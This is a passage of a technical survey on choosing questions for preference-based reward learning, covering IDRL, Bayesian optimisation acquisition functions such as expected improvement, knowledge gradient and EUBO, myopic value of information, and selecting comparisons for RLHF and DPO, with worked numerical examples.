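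Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, still chose questions for the information they would give, but the information was about which behaviour is best rather than about the whole reward function. In their example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes are unknown. Walls leave two routes that could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so only the person's ratings of the apple and the corn affect the choice of route. Those two ratings are enough, whereas learning how much the person likes every food would take four.

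Their method, IDRL for short, begins by drawing a reward function at random from the posterior and planning the best policy for it. Repeating this gives a set Π of policies that could plausibly be best. Write *G*(π) for the return of policy π, the total discounted reward the robot expects from following it. The robot picks the two policies whose difference in return it is least sure about,

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi' \in \Pi} H\big[G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid D\big],$$

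and then asks the question whose answer *y* should tell it most about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y \mid q, D\big).$$

*I* is the expected information gain about the named quantity. If the belief about rewards is Gaussian and the answers are ratings with Gaussian noise, both steps can be computed exactly and quickly. The robot picks the pair whose difference has the largest variance, then the question that will leave that difference with the smallest variance.

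Lindner and colleagues considered measuring information about which policy is best, but rejected it. It would require a probability for every possible policy, and it would lead the robot to ask about nearly tied policies, where a wrong choice barely reduces the return. Using the difference in return accounts for how much a wrong choice matters, though imperfectly. If one policy is certainly better than another by somewhere between 5 and 50 points, learning the exact number doesn't help the robot choose between them. IDRL avoids such questions only if it refreshes its set of policies, which removes the worse policy because it will no longer come out best in any random draw.

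A test with two simulated robots shows how much refreshing matters. Each robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated 20 clips of movement. The table gives the final policy's regret, averaged over 30 runs.

| How the robot chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
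| IDRL, policies planned once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, policies refreshed 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions for information gain about the reward did no better here than choosing them at random, because the questions were spread over the whole corridor. IDRL asked about clips near the start until the robot learned to move, then about clips further along. Its final reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time per run, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

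IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tests. In the driving simulator, it only slightly outperformed information gain. Lindner and colleagues also built a version with neural networks and tested it on eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons each. It learned good policies faster on average and was clearly ahead on a hopping robot, but on a running robot it did worse than choosing questions at random. Part of the average gain came from a richer pool of clips, since IDRL could also show clips of its candidate policies.

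### Agreement between plausible rewards

Both methods need a planner that can find good behaviour for any reward function. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, remove that requirement and leave it to the designer to say what makes two rewards alike. The designer supplies a function *f*(θ, θ′) that is high when the rewards with parameters θ and θ′ are similar in the way that matters. Ideally the robot would choose questions that make its learned reward similar to the true one. It doesn't know the true one, so it treats each plausible reward in turn as if it were true, and picks the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most:

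$$\sum_y p(y \mid q)\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta, \theta' \sim p(\cdot \mid y, q)}\big[f(\theta, \theta')\big].$$

Computed directly, this would need new posterior samples for every possible answer to every question. Bayes' rule avoids that. Each of the two posteriors equals the current belief times $p(y \mid \theta, q)/p(y \mid q)$, so the pair brings $p(y \mid q)^2$ into the denominator, and the weight $p(y \mid q)$ in front cancels one of the factors:

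$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta, \theta'}\big[p(y \mid \theta, q)\; p(y \mid \theta', q)\; f(\theta, \theta')\big]}{p(y \mid q)}.$$

The expectation is now over the current belief, so one set of samples serves for all the candidate questions.

In the heater shop, let *f* be 1 when two users should get the same heater and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn users should get the same heater with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The safety question raises this to 1 and the colour question leaves it at 0.68, so the assistant asks about safety. If instead *f* is 1 only when the two users match in both safety need and colour, the probability of a match starts at 0.34. The safety question raises it to 0.5 and the colour question to 0.68, so the assistant asks about colour.

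Ellis and colleagues prove that information gain is a special case. Let *f* be the logarithm of the posterior probability of θ, ignoring θ′. The average over θ′ then drops out and the score becomes

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q) \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y, q) \log p(\theta \mid y, q) = -\sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H[p(\theta \mid y, q)].$$

This is the negative of the expected remaining entropy. The entropy before asking is the same for every question, so the question with the highest information gain scores highest. The proof is correct but rather formal, because this *f* changes with the data and does not compare rewards. Ellis and colleagues themselves call the step a slight abuse of notation.

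Some choices of *f* can make an informative question look harmful. Suppose two users count as alike when their ideal temperatures are within one degree of each other, and a user's ideal is 19, 20 or 21 degrees with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Only 19 and 21 disagree, so two random draws agree with probability 0.875. The robot then asks whether the ideal is 20, and the user answers truthfully. Half the time the answer is yes, and two draws always agree. Otherwise, 19 and 21 remain equally likely, and two draws agree with probability 0.5. Expected agreement falls to 0.75 although the robot has learned something, so by this measure it would be better not to ask. This *f* fails the concavity condition that DeGroot set for measures of uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues guarantee that greedy questioning achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, but only for measures on which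 answers never reduce agreement and have diminishing returns. They acknowledge that common criteria in reward learning lack diminishing returns.

For their experiments they chose three measures. One counts two rewards as similar if each gives a high probability to the choices that the other predicts. Another is EPIC, a published distance between reward functions that treats rewards as identical when they differ only by scaling and shaping. The last compares how two rewards rank a set of trajectories $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$. It converts their total rewards *R* into shares,

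$$\rho_i(R) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(\xi_j)}},$$

and takes the distance between the two lists of shares. The choices and trajectories come from the target domain, where the robot will eventually use the reward, and the questions come from a source domain where answers are easier to get.

In the synthetic task, trajectories had 15 features, and ten were distributed differently in the target domain. Across 50 random reward functions, the choice-based and ranking-based rules both clearly beat information gain about the parameters.

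In the feeding task, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the learned reward was for a Jaco arm. Over 100 runs, all three new rules beat information gain on all three measures.

The Reddit task used real comments. The system asked which of two comments on a veterinary forum was better written, then judged comments on a philosophy forum. It described each comment by features such as reading difficulty, tone and relevance to the original post. The new rules again performed best, but the choice-based rule beat the ranking-based rule even on the ranking measure, so optimising for a measure one question at a time did not always give the best score on it.

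Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain. All the answers were simulated, including those about Reddit comments, where 50 random sets of weights represented readers' opinions on good writing. The new rules also used information about the target domain, which information gain about the parameters did not. The predictive information gain of Bickford Smith and colleagues could have used it, by measuring information about choices in that domain. Without a comparison with predictive information gain, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from replacing information with agreement and how much from knowing where the reward would be used.

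### When the two aims come apart

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by building two versions of the same method. Their robot asks for demonstrations instead of comparisons. It chooses a starting state, and an expert who sometimes errs shows what to do from there. One version chooses starting states to gain information about the reward. The other chooses them to gain information about whether, in each state, each action would be better than the robot's current choice, and if so, whether by more than a small tolerance. A variant weights each state by how often the robot expects to visit it.

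In a grid of 100 squares with a random reward on each and only two possible starting squares, the weighted variant reached zero regret within 50 demonstrations, while the version that learned the reward fell behind. The unweighted variant did about as well as the version that learned the reward, so the weighted variant's advantage came from ignoring squares the robot would rarely visit. In a grid of 64 squares where the robot could start anywhere, learning the reward and learning about regret worked equally well. Each result comes from 16 random grids. The results suggest that aiming at behaviour helps most when the robot will use only a small part of what it could learn, as Wilde and colleagues found with the 18 areas and Lindner and colleagues with the corridor.

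Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations the unweighted version needs before its policy is probably close to optimal. The bound is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 4 and tolerances of 0.1, it exceeds a trillion demonstrations.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that RLHF developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches and can ask few questions while a model is learning. It therefore uses those questions to identify the best policy rather than to improve the reward estimate.

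### How to score a learned reward

Some researchers object to judging a learned reward by the behaviour it produces. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) write that the regret of a trained policy "is not a suitable metric" for their work, because they study how to learn rewards, not how to optimise them. They measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones and how well the learned reward predicts comparisons held back from training.

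Others want to learn the reward itself. Bajgar and colleagues mention scientists who infer what motivates mice in a maze. Engineers may want to reuse a reward in a new task. IDRL aims at good behaviour in a single environment, and Lindner and colleagues concede that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises. They suggest aiming at good policies over a range of environments.

*CRED*, by Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), varies the environment but still seeks information about the reward weights. Before each question, the program searches for an imaginary environment, such as a street with a different surface, in which two plausible rewards would lead to trajectories different enough to help tell the rewards apart. The researchers told 25 participants what to prefer, so the true reward was known. Each participant answered six questions per task for each of three methods.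 The median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 for carrying a cup over a cluttered table and 0.78 for street navigation, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the better of the two rival methods. The difference on the table task was not statistically significant. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also tested the resulting policies in unfamiliar environments, where they did better than those of earlier methods. Neither version compares its method with a rule that aims at behaviour.

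Wilde and colleagues argue for judging estimates by behaviour even when the goal is to do well on new tasks. They drew 200 random estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users and checked how well the path error and the weight error in one driving scene predicted the path error in five others. The correlation was 0.92 for the path error and only 0.28 for the weight error. But in the building with 18 areas, neither error predicted anything about trips between other places, because a robot that has never had to cross a room has no reason to learn whether the user minds it going there.

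Another weakness of policy scores is that they may hardly depend on the reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) looked at benchmarks where a program learns a policy from recorded behaviour. On many of them, replacing every reward with zero or a constant gave policies about as good as the true reward did. If the recordings show mostly skilled behaviour, the program can do well by imitating them.

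This problem makes a recent result harder to interpret. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of tracking uncertainty in a neural reward model on 12 benchmark tasks, with 60 simulated comparisons each. The methods differed markedly in how well their rewards predicted new comparisons, but the policies trained on those rewards performed about equally well. The more accurate methods may have captured differences in reward that don't affect behaviour, as the behaviour camp would expect, or the policies may have been insensitive to the reward. Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with all rewards set to zero, and these did worst on most tasks, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out for every task.

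A fair test would give each rule the same number of questions in one group of tasks, then use the learned rewards to plan in others, some similar and some where previously irrelevant features matter. If the rules that aim at behaviour lost their advantage as the tasks changed, that would support learning the parameters for reuse. If they kept it, accuracy about the parameters would be hard to defend as a goal for engineers, though not for the scientists studying mice. The test would need real people's answers, policies trained on zero reward as a check, and an information-gain rule given as much information about the later tasks as the other rules. Wilde and colleagues' comparison of driving scenes comes closest, but it used randomly drawn weights instead of rewards learned from either rule's questions.

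## Looking only one question ahead: the dispute in Bayesian optimisation

A bakery wants the best recipe for a new loaf. It could vary the flour, proving time and oven temperature in many combinations, but each trial uses a batch of dough and an afternoon of a tasting panel's time, so it can test perhaps thirty. Engineers have the same problem when they tune machine-learning programs or design chemicals. They usually use Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the input that gives an unknown function its highest value when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources.

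The program models the whole function, usually with a Gaussian process, which gives each input *x* an expected value μ(*x*) and a margin of uncertainty. The model also links similar inputs, so a good loaf at 220 degrees raises the estimate for 225. Before each trial, the program scores every possible next trial with an acquisition function and runs the one with the highest score. Researchers in this field disagree about how to score trials, much as others disagree about how to choose questions for people. They have also argued at length about a weakness in the usual decision-based scores, which value each trial as if it were the last.

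### Scoring the final choice, or knowledge of the best

Write *D* for the results so far and *f*⁺ for the best of them. Expected improvement is the amount by which a new result *y* should beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero:

$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\max(y - f^+,\, 0)\big].$$

The knowledge gradient is the expected rise in the highest estimate anywhere, whether or not the program has tried that input:

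$$\text{KG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{x'} \mu_{\text{new}}(x')\Big] - \max_{x'} \mu(x').$$

Entropy search ignores the height of the function and measures how much the trial should reveal about where the best input *x*\* lies:

$$\text{ES}(x) = H[x^* \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[x^* \mid D, (x, y)].$$

Suppose the bakery has three recipes and one trial left, and the panel's scores contain no noise.

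| Recipe | What the bakery believes about its score | EI | KG | ES (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8, already tested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeded | 7.8 or 8.2, equally likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Rye | 12 with probability 0.1, otherwise 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |

Entropy search tests the seeded loaf, because the bakery has little idea whether it beats the plain one. But that test can raise the final loaf's score by at most 0.2, while testing the rye might raise it by 4. A variant called max-value entropy search measures information about the best score instead of the best recipe. It gives the same numbers here, because the difference between 8 and 8.2 counts as much towards entropy as the difference between 8 and 12.

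Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient assign different values to a trial when an untested recipe already looks best. Suppose a bakery's plain loaf scores 8, and an untested sourdough is equally likely to score 7 or 12. Expected improvement gives a trial of the sourdough 2 points, since half the time it beats the plain loaf by 4. The knowledge gradient gives it only 0.5, because the bakery could have sold the sourdough untested, with an expected score of 9.5, and the trial raises the expected score of the loaf it sells to 10.

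### Which decision each score assumes

Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, trace these differences to the decision that follows the trials. They use DeGroot's generalised entropy, which is the smallest expected loss under a belief, and show that each score is the expected fall in this entropy for a particular menu and loss.

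| Score | Final action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy search | Report a distribution *q* for the best input | −log *q*(*x*\*) |
| Knowledge gradient | Name any input *a* | −*f*(*a*) |
| Expected improvement | Name an input *a* already tried, including the latest | −*f*(*a*) |

A bakery that can sell only recipes the panel has tasted should therefore use expected improvement, and one that can sell an untested recipe should use the knowledge gradient. Entropy search suits somebody who publishes a probability for each recipe and is scored with a logarithmic penalty. A laboratory mapping where good materials might lie comes closer to this case than most bakeries do.

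The same construction gives scores for decisions that had none. If the bakery will launch *k* loaves and cares only about the most popular, the action is a set of *k* recipes and the loss is

$$\ell(f, a) = -\max\big(f(a_1), \dots, f(a_k)\big).$$

The best second loaf is then one that scores well on average and is likely to succeed where the first fails. Neiswanger and colleagues also build scores for finding several good but dissimilar inputs and for finding inputs whose values follow a desired sequence.

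Every score in this family selects the trial that would be best if it were the last. Changing the loss therefore does not make a score account for later trials. Entropy search has the same problem. In the earlier example of two flatmates, asking either one alone gave no information about whether they agree.

### One warning changes nothing, but two do

In the earlier shop example, the user has a safety need with probability 0.2 and gives the right answer 70% of the time. One answer provides 0.08 bits of information but has no value for the decision, because even an answer reporting a need raises its probability only to 0.37, below the 0.4 at which heater B becomes the better buy. An assistant using a one-step rule therefore buys heater A without asking.

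Now let the assistant ask two questions about safety, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Both answers are warnings with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.7^2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^2 = 0.17,$$

and two warnings raise the probability of a need to 0.58. Heater A is then worth 4.24 and heater B still 6, so the assistant switches. The pair of questions is worth

$$0.17 \times (6 - 4.24) \approx 0.30.$$

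Further questions of the same kind add value unevenly.

| Number of answers | Total value | Value per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

An assistant that maximises information about the safety need would keep asking, since the second answer adds another 0.07 bits on average. But it would keep asking even when no answer could improve the choice of heater. If heater A were worth 7 to a user with the need, for example, it would be the better buy for everybody, yet the answers would carry as many bits as before.

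Researchers on recommender systems recognised this problem early. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2003), in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, warn that a one-step rule cannot discover a pair of questions that would greatly change a recommendation together if neither would have any effect alone. They used the rule anyway because looking further ahead took too much computation. Their program learned from the film ratings of 4,831 people, then asked each of 1,000 others to rate one more film and recommended another. Using EVOI to choose which film to ask about improved the recommendations significantly more than choosing at random, especially when the program knew only a few of the person's ratings. Asking about the films whose ratings varied most across the population, as measured by entropy, did no better than choosing at random. This rule differs from information gain because it ignores what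 a rating would reveal about the person's other tastes.

### Why the first measurement may be worth so little

*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies the general problem of choosing the best of several alternatives after a limited number of noisy measurements. The value of measuring one alternative repeatedly often follows an S-curve, which is nearly flat at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off.

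Suppose the bakery can already count on a loaf worth ζ and wonders about a new one. Its belief about the new loaf is normal with mean μ and precision τ (one divided by the variance), and each tasting adds precision κ. After *n* tastings its estimate will have moved from μ by a random amount with standard deviation

$$s_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\tau} - \frac{1}{\tau + n\kappa}}.$$

The tastings matter only if they move the estimate across ζ. If the new loaf starts well below ζ and one tasting can move the estimate only slightly, that tasting is worth practically nothing. More tastings can move the estimate further, which makes it many times more likely to cross ζ.

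Frazier and Powell worked out where the value of another measurement peaks. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, restate the result. Let *z* be the distance between μ and ζ in prior standard deviations. Each further measurement is worth more than the one before until the ratio *n*κ/τ reaches

$$\frac{(z^2 - 1) + \sqrt{(z^2 - 1)^2 + 16z^2}}{8}.$$

This is 0 at *z* = 0, 0.5 at *z* = 1 and about 1.44 at *z* = 2. If one tasting carries a tenth as much information as the prior, each tasting adds more value than the one before for the first five tastings when the loaf starts one standard deviation below ζ, and for about the first 14 when it starts two below.

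Frazier and Powell found that, when many alternatives look the same at the outset, it is often better to measure a few properly than to measure them all. Suppose the bakery has the same prior belief about each of 100 recipes and can run 100 tastings, each with a noise variance 16 times the prior variance. If it tests every recipe once, the winner should be 0.61 prior standard deviations above average. If it tests only ten recipes, ten times each, the winner should be 0.95 above.

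The knowledge gradient can still find the best option eventually. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved in 2008 that it does so in their setting, as *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* recounts. With normally distributed noise, an extreme result could always change the choice, so no useful measurement has a value of exactly zero. A yes-or-no answer cannot be extreme, which is why the safety question can score zero. Looking only one question ahead causes problems when measurements cost something or the budget runs out before the best option is found. In the usual case, described in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009), the program stops because it finds no single measurement worth its cost, although a series of them would have been.

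Some theorists dispute how fundamental the problem is. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces the S-curve to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, and proves that it disappears if each amount of information comes in the form most useful for the decision. In the heater shop, the best possible signal with as much information as one safety answer would be worth about 0.24 instead of 0. It would flag only about 30% of users with a need but only 3% of the others, so a flag would justify switching to heater B. An assistant can rarely get such a signal, because it has to use questions people can answer.

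The harm from looking only one question ahead also depends on the shape of the loss. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, study decisions with losses such as squared error. If a thermostat is set to the mean of a belief about the preferred temperature, every answer moves the setting a little, so even a weak first answer improves it. The harm is greatest when the choice is between a few widely separated options.

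### Looking further ahead, or valuing a block

The obvious remedy, which Boutilier and colleagues name, is to look several questions ahead. Suppose each question in the heater shop carries a penalty of 0.1. An assistant that looks two steps ahead asks the first question, then asks the second only if the first answer was a warning. On average, its penalties total 0.138 and it gains 0.30. But the number of cases grows rapidly with each step. With 1,000 possible yes-or-no questions, an exhaustive program has to consider 2,000 combinations of question and answer for one step, four million for two and eight billion for three. Better algorithms need far fewer, but *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) still puts the running time of look-ahead methods at several minutes per question, too slow for a conversation.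 Rossa and colleagues' Action-BED moves most of the computation to a training stage before the first question.

A cheaper remedy is to value repeated measurements as a block. Frazier and Powell's version, called KG(\*), credits each alternative with its highest average value per measurement, over every possible number of measurements:

$$\text{KG}^{*}(x) = \max_{n \ge 1} \frac{\text{value of measuring } x \text{ } n \text{ times}}{n}.$$

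For the safety question, the maximum is 0.15, at two answers, so an assistant that loses 0.1 per question would start asking. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends the same calculation to scientists with noisy experiments, and likens trusting a single success or failure to judging a baseball player after one at-bat. The block has to consist of similar measurements, so the calculation would not help with the two flatmates, where asking the same person twice is useless.

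Hu and colleagues tested this idea on customer ratings. A company sends one questionnaire before choosing, say, six of 60 products for a subscription box. In one simulation, a rule that assigned ratings one at a time, each to the product where it would help most, left most products unrated and lost about 10% more value than spreading the ratings evenly. Valuing ratings in blocks fixed this. With a correct prior, the block rule lost 15 to 81% less value than an even spread in simulations, and 6 to 25% less with real film ratings.

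They also tried collecting ratings for the products they were least sure about. If beliefs about the products are normal and independent, and every rating is equally precise, this rule also maximises information gain about the products' values. It did no better than spreading the ratings evenly. Information gain therefore keeps a system asking questions, but it does not direct them to the products near the borderline. The questions that fixed the short-sighted rule were chosen for their effect on the box.

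### When a person can only compare

The tasting panel may be unable to score a loaf but still know which of two loaves is better. Preferential Bayesian optimisation learns from such comparisons alone. The one-step value of a comparison is slow to compute, as it was for large catalogues.

Lin and colleagues replace it with the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

$$\text{EUBO}(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(x_1), f(x_2)\}\big].$$

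This is the value of the pair as a shortlist. They prove that, if answers contain no errors, a pair that maximises EUBO also maximises the one-step value. This extends Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem from finite catalogues to continuous ranges of designs. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extend the result to choices among *q* options.

For people who make mistakes, both papers offer a bound. Let λ be the noise level in the logistic response model, equal to 1/β. Astudillo and colleagues prove that the selected question, asked of a person who errs, is worth at least as much as the best possible question asked of a person who never errs, minus

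$$\lambda\, W\!\left(\frac{q-1}{e}\right),$$

where *W* is the Lambert function, the inverse of $w \mapsto we^w$. For two options this comes to 0.28λ, the same constant as in Viappiani and Boutilier's bound. It rises to 0.60λ for four options and 0.81λ for six, so the guarantee weakens as the list grows.

In simulations by Astudillo and colleagues, however, every rule tested did better with four options per question than with two, and their own rule, qEUBO, gained the most. They used six test problems, including the design of a car body, a set of 100 kinds of sushi that real people had ranked, and an animation of fire for which they had collected 100 real comparisons. After some random questions, they used each rule to choose 150 more. With two options per question, qEUBO came closest to the best option on every problem except the car.

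One of the losing methods was multinomial predictive entropy search, which picks the question that should reveal most about which option is best. Its loss is weaker evidence against that aim than it seems, because the score contains an integral that nobody can compute exactly, and Astudillo and colleagues note that a poor approximation can spoil the results. It was also the slowest method, taking 13 to 25 seconds per question compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO.

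The two rules performed more similarly in Lin and colleagues' comparison. They simulated people who chose the worse option 10% of the time and who judged the outcomes of engineering designs, such as a vehicle's weight and crash safety. The rival rule, BALD, maximises information gain about the utility function. When questions were restricted to outcomes that some design could plausibly achieve, BALD did only slightly worse than EUBO. When EUBO could select any combination of outcomes, questions were wasted on combinations that no design could achieve. Restricting the questions to achievable outcomes helped both rules, and perhaps mattered more than the choice between them.

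### A trap for expected improvement

Some researchers had reused expected improvement for comparisons. It often works, but Astudillo and colleagues prove that it can fail even with unlimited questions.

Suppose the bakery's current loaf is worth exactly 8. It has two new recipes, which share an untried flour. If the flour is good, one recipe is worth 10 and the other 9. If it is bad, they are worth 5 and 4. The flour is equally likely to be good or bad, and each new recipe is equally likely to be the better one. Expected improvement is 1 point for comparing the two new recipes and 0.75 for comparing one of them with the current loaf, since the current loaf cannot improve on itself. So the panel compares the new recipes. They differ by one point whether the flour is good or bad, so the panel learns nothing about the flour from its answers. As long as the panel sometimes errs, some doubt remains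 about which new recipe is better, and the same comparison keeps scoring highest.

EUBO gives 7.5 to comparing the new recipes and 8.75 to comparing one with the current loaf, so it selects the useful question first. Both rules look one step ahead, but expected improvement fails here because it assumes that trying a loaf reveals its score, which is true of measurements but not of comparisons. Astudillo and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions that include a finite set of options, the expected regret of their own rule after *n* questions shrinks faster than 1/*n*.

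### The exact value, with the wrong noise

EUBO leaves human error out of the score. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, put it back, and found that the exact one-step value of a comparison has a simple formula after all. They assume a Gaussian process and a probit response model, which resembles the logistic one but uses the normal curve. Write Δ for *f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂) and set the variance of the noise to 1. If the person prefers *x*₁, the estimate for any option *x* becomes

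$$\mu(x) + \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)} \cdot \frac{\text{Cov}[f(x), \Delta]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[\Delta] + 1}}, \qquad t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[\Delta] + 1}}.$$

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. An option's estimated value changes more when the answer is surprising, and only if that value is correlated with the difference in value between *x*₁ and *x*₂. Since there are only two possible answers, the program can find the best option after each one and average their estimated values without simulation.

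On six standard test functions, each with 20 random starts, the exact rule beat or matched EUBO and the other methods in nearly every case. With a little noise, it lost on only one function. Ordinary expected improvement, not adjusted for comparisons, was also competitive, so the trap above may be uncommon except when the incumbent's value is already well known.

In one case study, on a function of two variables, EUBO came closer to the maximum than the exact rule after 50 questions (0.0182 away, compared with 0.0191). The simulated person never made a mistake, but the exact rule assumed a noise level of 1. Under that assumption, answers about similar options are unreliable, so the rule avoided comparing them and chose pairs on either side of its best guess. EUBO compared options close to the best guess. The difference is tiny and comes from a single case, but it shows that the exact rule's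 calculation is only correct if the assumed noise level is correct.

Ignoring noise can also compensate for looking only one question ahead. Suppose the assistant in the heater shop shows the user both heaters, and the user picks the wrong one 30% of the time, independently on each occasion. As with the safety question, the exact one-step value is 0, so an assistant using that value doesn't ask. An assistant using EUBO assumes the next answer will be reliable and values it at 9.2 − 8 = 1.2, so it asks, and it asks again if the user picks heater B. The two answers together are worth 0.30. But if each question reduced the total value by 0.5, no series of these answers would be worth asking for, and an assistant using EUBO would still ask the first question.

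### Answers of "no difference", and answers in words

People often cannot tell two options apart, and information-based rules have done well when people are allowed to say so. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) compare each new candidate with the one before it, as a food laboratory must when samples cool quickly. Their rule chooses candidates for the information they give about the highest achievable utility, and their response model assumes that people notice no difference below a certain threshold. The rule had lower average regret than an adapted EUBO on all seven test functions, where 10 to 34% of random comparisons would end in "no difference". When every answer was definite, EUBO had the lowest regret.

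Most of that advantage seems to come from the response model. When Erarslan and colleagues kept the information-based rule but set the threshold to zero, the rule did worse than EUBO on four functions, better on one and equally well on two. The rule for choosing questions also mattered, since two simpler rules did worse than the information-based one when all three used the full response model. But nobody has yet tested EUBO with the same response model, which is needed to compare the two aims fairly.

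In *LILO*, Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026) let people answer in ordinary sentences. A language model uses everything a person has written to predict which of two experimental results they would prefer, and an optimiser learns from these labels. When labels were few, choosing the pairs with qEUBO gave better results than choosing them at random, but the advantage shrank as the number of labels per round rose from 8 to 32. The researchers picked the next experiments using a form of expected improvement, and they describe two common alternatives as viable.

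The form of the answer made a larger difference. One written message per round could help more than 8 to 16 comparisons, mainly in the early rounds, because a message such as "keep it light, and never mind the cost" can settle many comparisons at once. In these tests, a second language model given a description of the true preferences played the person, and real people may express themselves less clearly.

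## Choosing comparisons for training language models

Developers of language models also learn from comparisons, but they use them to choose a policy, which is much more complex than a loaf or a car body because it gives a probability to every possible response to every prompt. A developer collects prompts, has one or more models write several responses to each, picks two of them and asks an annotator which is better. In standard RLHF, the developer trains a reward model on these labels, then uses it to train the language model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the language model directly on the labels.

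Both methods usually start from the same objective. The policy π should write responses *y* with a high reward *r*, but it should stay close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \tau\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the strength of the penalty. As Liu and colleagues explain, the best policy reweights the reference policy by reward:

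$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\tau}.$$

DPO uses this formula in reverse. Any policy implies reward differences equal to τ times the differences in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO puts these into the logistic response model and adjusts the policy until the response model predicts the labels well.

A rule for choosing comparisons can target any stage of this process. It can select comparisons for estimating the reward model's parameters, or only the differences in reward between responses. It can also target the policy gap, which is the shortfall in *J* between the trained policy and the best one, or directly target the trained model's quality as measured by benchmarks or users.

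The policy gap depends on only some errors in the reward. If training is perfect but uses an estimate $\hat r$, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ falls short by

$$\tau\, \text{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \approx \frac{1}{2\tau}\, \text{Var}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\big[\hat r(x, y) - r(x, y)\big],$$

where the approximation holds for errors that are small compared with τ. An error that raises the score of every response equally costs nothing. Errors about responses that the policy would almost never write cost almost nothing.

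### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model scores responses on how detailed they are and whether they cite a source. The developer's beliefs about the weights of these two features are independent, with means of 0 and variances of 4 for detail and 1 for sources. The developer can label a pair of responses that differs by one unit in either detail or sources. With either pair, both answers are equally likely, so under the logistic model the comparison has an information weight of ½ × ½ = ¼.

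D-optimal methods score a comparison by how much it raises the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix:

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \tfrac14 \times 4\right) = 0.69, \qquad \ln\!\left(1 + \tfrac14 \times 1\right) = 0.22.$$

If the beliefs stay roughly Gaussian, the information gain is half of each figure, about 0.35 and 0.11 nats. The pair that differs in detail scores about three times as high on either scale.

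Now suppose the model will write one-line answers for a search engine, which differ only in whether they cite a source. The first pair halves the variance of the weight on detail, but that weight doesn't affect the choice between answers because they all have the same level of detail. The second pair cuts the variance of the weight on sources from 1 to 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, and the expected policy gap falls by about a fifth. For a model that writes essays of varying detail, the first pair could easily be the better choice.

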